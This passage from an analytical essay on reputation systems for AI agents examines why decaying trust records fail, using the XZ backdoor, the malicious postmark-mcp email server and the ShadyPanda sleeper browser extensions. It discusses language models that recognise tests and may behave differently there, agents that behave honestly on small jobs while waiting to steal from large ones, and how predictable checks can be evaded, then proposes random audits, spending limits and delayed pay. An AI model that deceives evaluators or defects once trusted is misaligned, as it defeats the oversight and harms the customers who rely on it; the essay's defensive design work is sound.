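Przymus and Durieux examined the project's full history and found that only eight of Jia Tan's changes were malicious. Most of the other work was on documentation and translations, which keep a contributor visibly active and attract little scrutiny. Some of Jia Tan's behaviour, such as the amount of time invested, looks suspicious in hindsight, but Przymus and Durieux conclude that it would have been hard to tell apart from an enthusiastic honest contributor's.

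No plausible half-life would have helped. With a half-life of three months, Jia Tan's first contribution would have kept less than 0.2% of its weight by February 2024, but Jia Tan had done most of the project's maintenance in 2023, so a record of the last year would still have looked excellent. Forgetting might even have helped the attacker. Collin had looked after the project since 2009 and was handing over more and more of the work, so a score that favoured recent activity would have ranked Jia Tan above him.

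A permission that expired every six months would also have failed because Jia Tan was active enough to renew it. The fake accounts were better evidence, but they would not have appeared in a record of Jia Tan's own conduct.

#### postmark-mcp

AI assistants can use outside tools through programs called MCP servers (MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for such connections). One of these, postmark-mcp, let assistants send email. The first 15 versions worked properly, but the 16th secretly copied every email to an address the developer controlled, according to Koi Security, which discovered the theft. Postmark, the email company whose name the package used, also said the package had built trust over 15 versions.

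The fifteen good versions of postmark-mcp were all released within about two days, although Koi wrote of tools that can be legitimate for months before they turn malicious. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates the first version to 15 September 2025, and The Hacker News (2025) dates the malicious one to 17 September.

Forgetting could not have removed such a recent history. Even with a half-life of three days, Cairn's formula would have given the package a score between 0.81 and 0.87 on the day it turned malicious, assuming every harmless version had earned one perfect rating. Much of the package's apparent trustworthiness also came from outside its release history. The developer had copied Postmark's own code and used the same name, and Koi noted that the developer had a convincing professional profile.

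A minimum age for package versions would have worked better than forgetting. The developer had deleted the package by 25 September, eight days after the malicious version appeared, so a company that installed only versions at least ten days old would have avoided it. This works only if someone else finds the problem during those ten days. In this case, Koi's monitoring software flagged the change in behaviour without relying on reports of bad experiences.

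#### Browser extensions

Browser extensions can often see every page a person visits. According to Security Boulevard's *ShadyPanda’s Years-Long Browser Hack Infected 4.3 Million Users* (2025), a group that researchers call ShadyPanda ran five extensions that worked normally for years. One of them, Clean Master, earned "Featured" and "Verified" labels. In mid-2024, when the five together had more than 300,000 installations, an automatic update turned them into spyware that could fetch new instructions every hour.

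In *“Sleeper” browser extensions woke up as spyware on 4 million devices* (2025), Malwarebytes says all 4.3 million affected users had extensions that behaved normally for seven years. According to Security Boulevard's more precise account, about 4 million of them had other extensions, which the same publisher released in 2023, so only about 300,000 had the older extensions that behaved normally for years. Malwarebytes also calls a wait of several years exceptional and reports that the group learned from an earlier fraud in 2023 that it could get away with malicious updates. The group may therefore have decided to exploit the older extensions only after those years of normal behavior, in which case a trust record couldn't have revealed the plan any earlier.

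A twelve-month window would have shown nothing wrong in mid-2024. By mid-2025, it would have contained only entries from after the malicious update. But if users hadn't noticed the spying, they would have filed no bad ratings, and the score would still have been good even with a shorter half-life.

A reset after every update would have been more useful if the store had inspected the new version before restoring its labels. Malwarebytes reports that Google vets new extensions carefully but gives updates less attention. Inspection might still have failed, because the spyware hid its code and behaved innocently when someone opened the browser's developer tools.

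Researchers can sometimes use evidence other than conduct to identify a suspect before it defects. Koi linked ShadyPanda's campaigns through shared infrastructure and similar code. Briefly's *DarkSpectre Browser Extension Campaigns Exposed After Impacting 8.8 Million Users Worldwide* reports that Koi has attributed another 85 extensions, all still harmless, to a group it believes is building an audience for later attacks. Their conduct so far would give them clean records. Koi could be wrong about some of them, so removing all 85 from a store might exclude some that would never have become harmful.

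### Why small jobs and obvious tests prove little

Completing a thousand $20 jobs honestly is weak evidence of what an agent would do with $1 million, because an agent waiting for the larger sum would also complete the small jobs honestly. Such an agent only has to recognise which jobs are worth stealing from, and it can usually tell from the amount of money or access involved.

Tests have the same weakness if an agent can recognise them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six language models as they read prompts from tests and from ordinary use. For each model, a simple classifier using this activity could tell the two kinds of prompt apart with an AUROC above 0.7. AUROC is the chance that the classifier scores a random test prompt higher than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The result shows that the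 models contain information about whether they are being tested, but not that they act on it.

AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the press release for an assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that some models can distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because it thinks someone is testing it, or badly because it thinks its actions in a simulation have no consequences. A record built from obvious tests could therefore make an agent look safer or more dangerous than it is.

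Developers can look for this problem by counting how often a model mentions that it might be in a test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a language model called Beam did this in safety tests and in real use. The rates were similar except in one test, which measured resistance to attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. That is mildly reassuring, but the report cautions that a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it.

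GPT-6 Astra mentioned tests much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it wrote out less of its reasoning overall, according to the AI news publication Transformer. Apollo Research, an independent group that tested Astra before its release, concluded that its low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Astra never went beyond its authorised target in the test mentioned earlier, but a customer can't assume that it would behave as well on a job where it had much more to gain.

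A keeper could respond by recording how much was at stake in each job. An agent with a thousand $20 jobs and none above $500 would then have no record for a $50,000 contract. This prevents a customer from mistaking a good record on small jobs for evidence about large ones, but somebody still has to give the agent its first large job.

### What has to accompany forgetting

A market can make theft unprofitable without knowing which agents are honest. Let X be the most that an agent can take in one job. Let q be the chance that someone checks the job before the agent gets away with the gain, and assume the worst case, in which nobody notices a theft that escapes the check. An agent caught stealing gets nothing from the theft and loses future business worth L, along with pay worth H that the market has not yet released. Theft is then unprofitable if

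(1 − q)X < q(L + H).

The left side is the expected gain and the right side is the expected loss. Rearranged, the inequality gives the lowest rate of checking that works:

q > X / (X + L + H).

Suppose the future business is worth $2,000 to the agent and the unreleased pay is worth $1,000.

| Most the agent can take in one job | $100 | $1,000 | $5,000 | $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of jobs that someone must check | 3.2% | 25% | 62.5% | 97.1% |

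The length of the agent's good record doesn't appear in the formula. It matters only if it changes the value of future business or leads customers to entrust the agent with more. Forgetting can change the required rate in the same two ways. If the market deletes the record of a theft so early that the lost business is worth only $1,000, the required rate for a $1,000 job rises from 25% to 33%. If forgetting good entries makes customers entrust less, X and the required rate both fall, but limiting X directly has the same effect without discarding evidence.

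#### Limits on what the agent can take

With a check rate of 25%, the agent in the example is safe to trust with up to $1,000 at a time. A market could enforce this by setting a spending limit or splitting a large job so that the agent needs new approval at each stage.

The limit has to cover everything the agent can take at once. If 100 customers each let an agent handle $1,000 at the same time, it can steal $100,000. Each user of Clean Master gave its publisher access to only one person's browser, but the publisher could reach hundreds of thousands of people with one update. A store could reduce what a publisher gains from such an attack by sending each update to 1% of users first and inspecting the results before sending it to the rest.

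Delegation Risk Framework recommends starting agents on low-stakes work and gradually raising the stakes. This filters out impatient cheats and limits the damage while trust is low. But if access grows with the length of the record, the market rewards agents that wait to defect. Access should increase only when checks or penalties increase with it.

#### Delayed payment

Holding back pay makes an agent lose more money if it is caught and gives customers time to notice a problem. Unlike a stake, it doesn't require the agent to have money before it starts working. But honest agents have to wait for their income, and the method quickly becomes impractical as jobs get larger. To make a $5,000 theft unprofitable with a check rate of 25%, the market in the example would have to hold back more than $13,000, or the pay for 130 jobs at $100 each.

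Delay helped in the XZ case, although no payment was involved. Large Linux distributions try out new software in test versions before including it in their stable ones. The malicious code had reached only some of the test versions when the Microsoft developer found it. Jia Tan had been trying to shorten the delay, writing to a Fedora developer in late February and, on the day of the discovery, asking Ubuntu to adopt the new version. The delay gave people time to find the code but didn't guarantee that anyone would, and Przymus and Durieux attribute the discovery partly to luck.

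#### Random checks that never stop

Many customers would check a new agent often and a trusted one rarely. In the example, lowering the check rate from 25% to 2% reduces the largest safe exposure from $1,000 to $61. If the rate falls to zero after enough good jobs, a patient agent only has to wait until then. The marketplaces that hosted ShadyPanda's extensions came close to this, according to Koi, because they examined extensions at submission and did not monitor them afterwards.

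The checks should be random, because an agent that can predict them will steal between them. Delegation Risk Framework surveys inspection games, in which the inspector commits to a random policy and the inspected party chooses its best response. The check rate therefore has to be high enough to work even if the agent knows it.

A market can avoid the problems with recognisable tests by auditing a random selection of completed real jobs before it releases the payment or the finished work. The agent can't tell while working which jobs the market will choose. This doesn't help if the agent can copy a customer's data or move money during the job, since the loss would come before the audit. Those actions need approval in advance or a lower limit.

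If a model with its own aims, rather than the operator, decides to steal, L and H may both be zero for the model. The inequality then can't hold at any check rate below 100%, so the customer has to check every action that could cause serious harm or make the model unable to take it.
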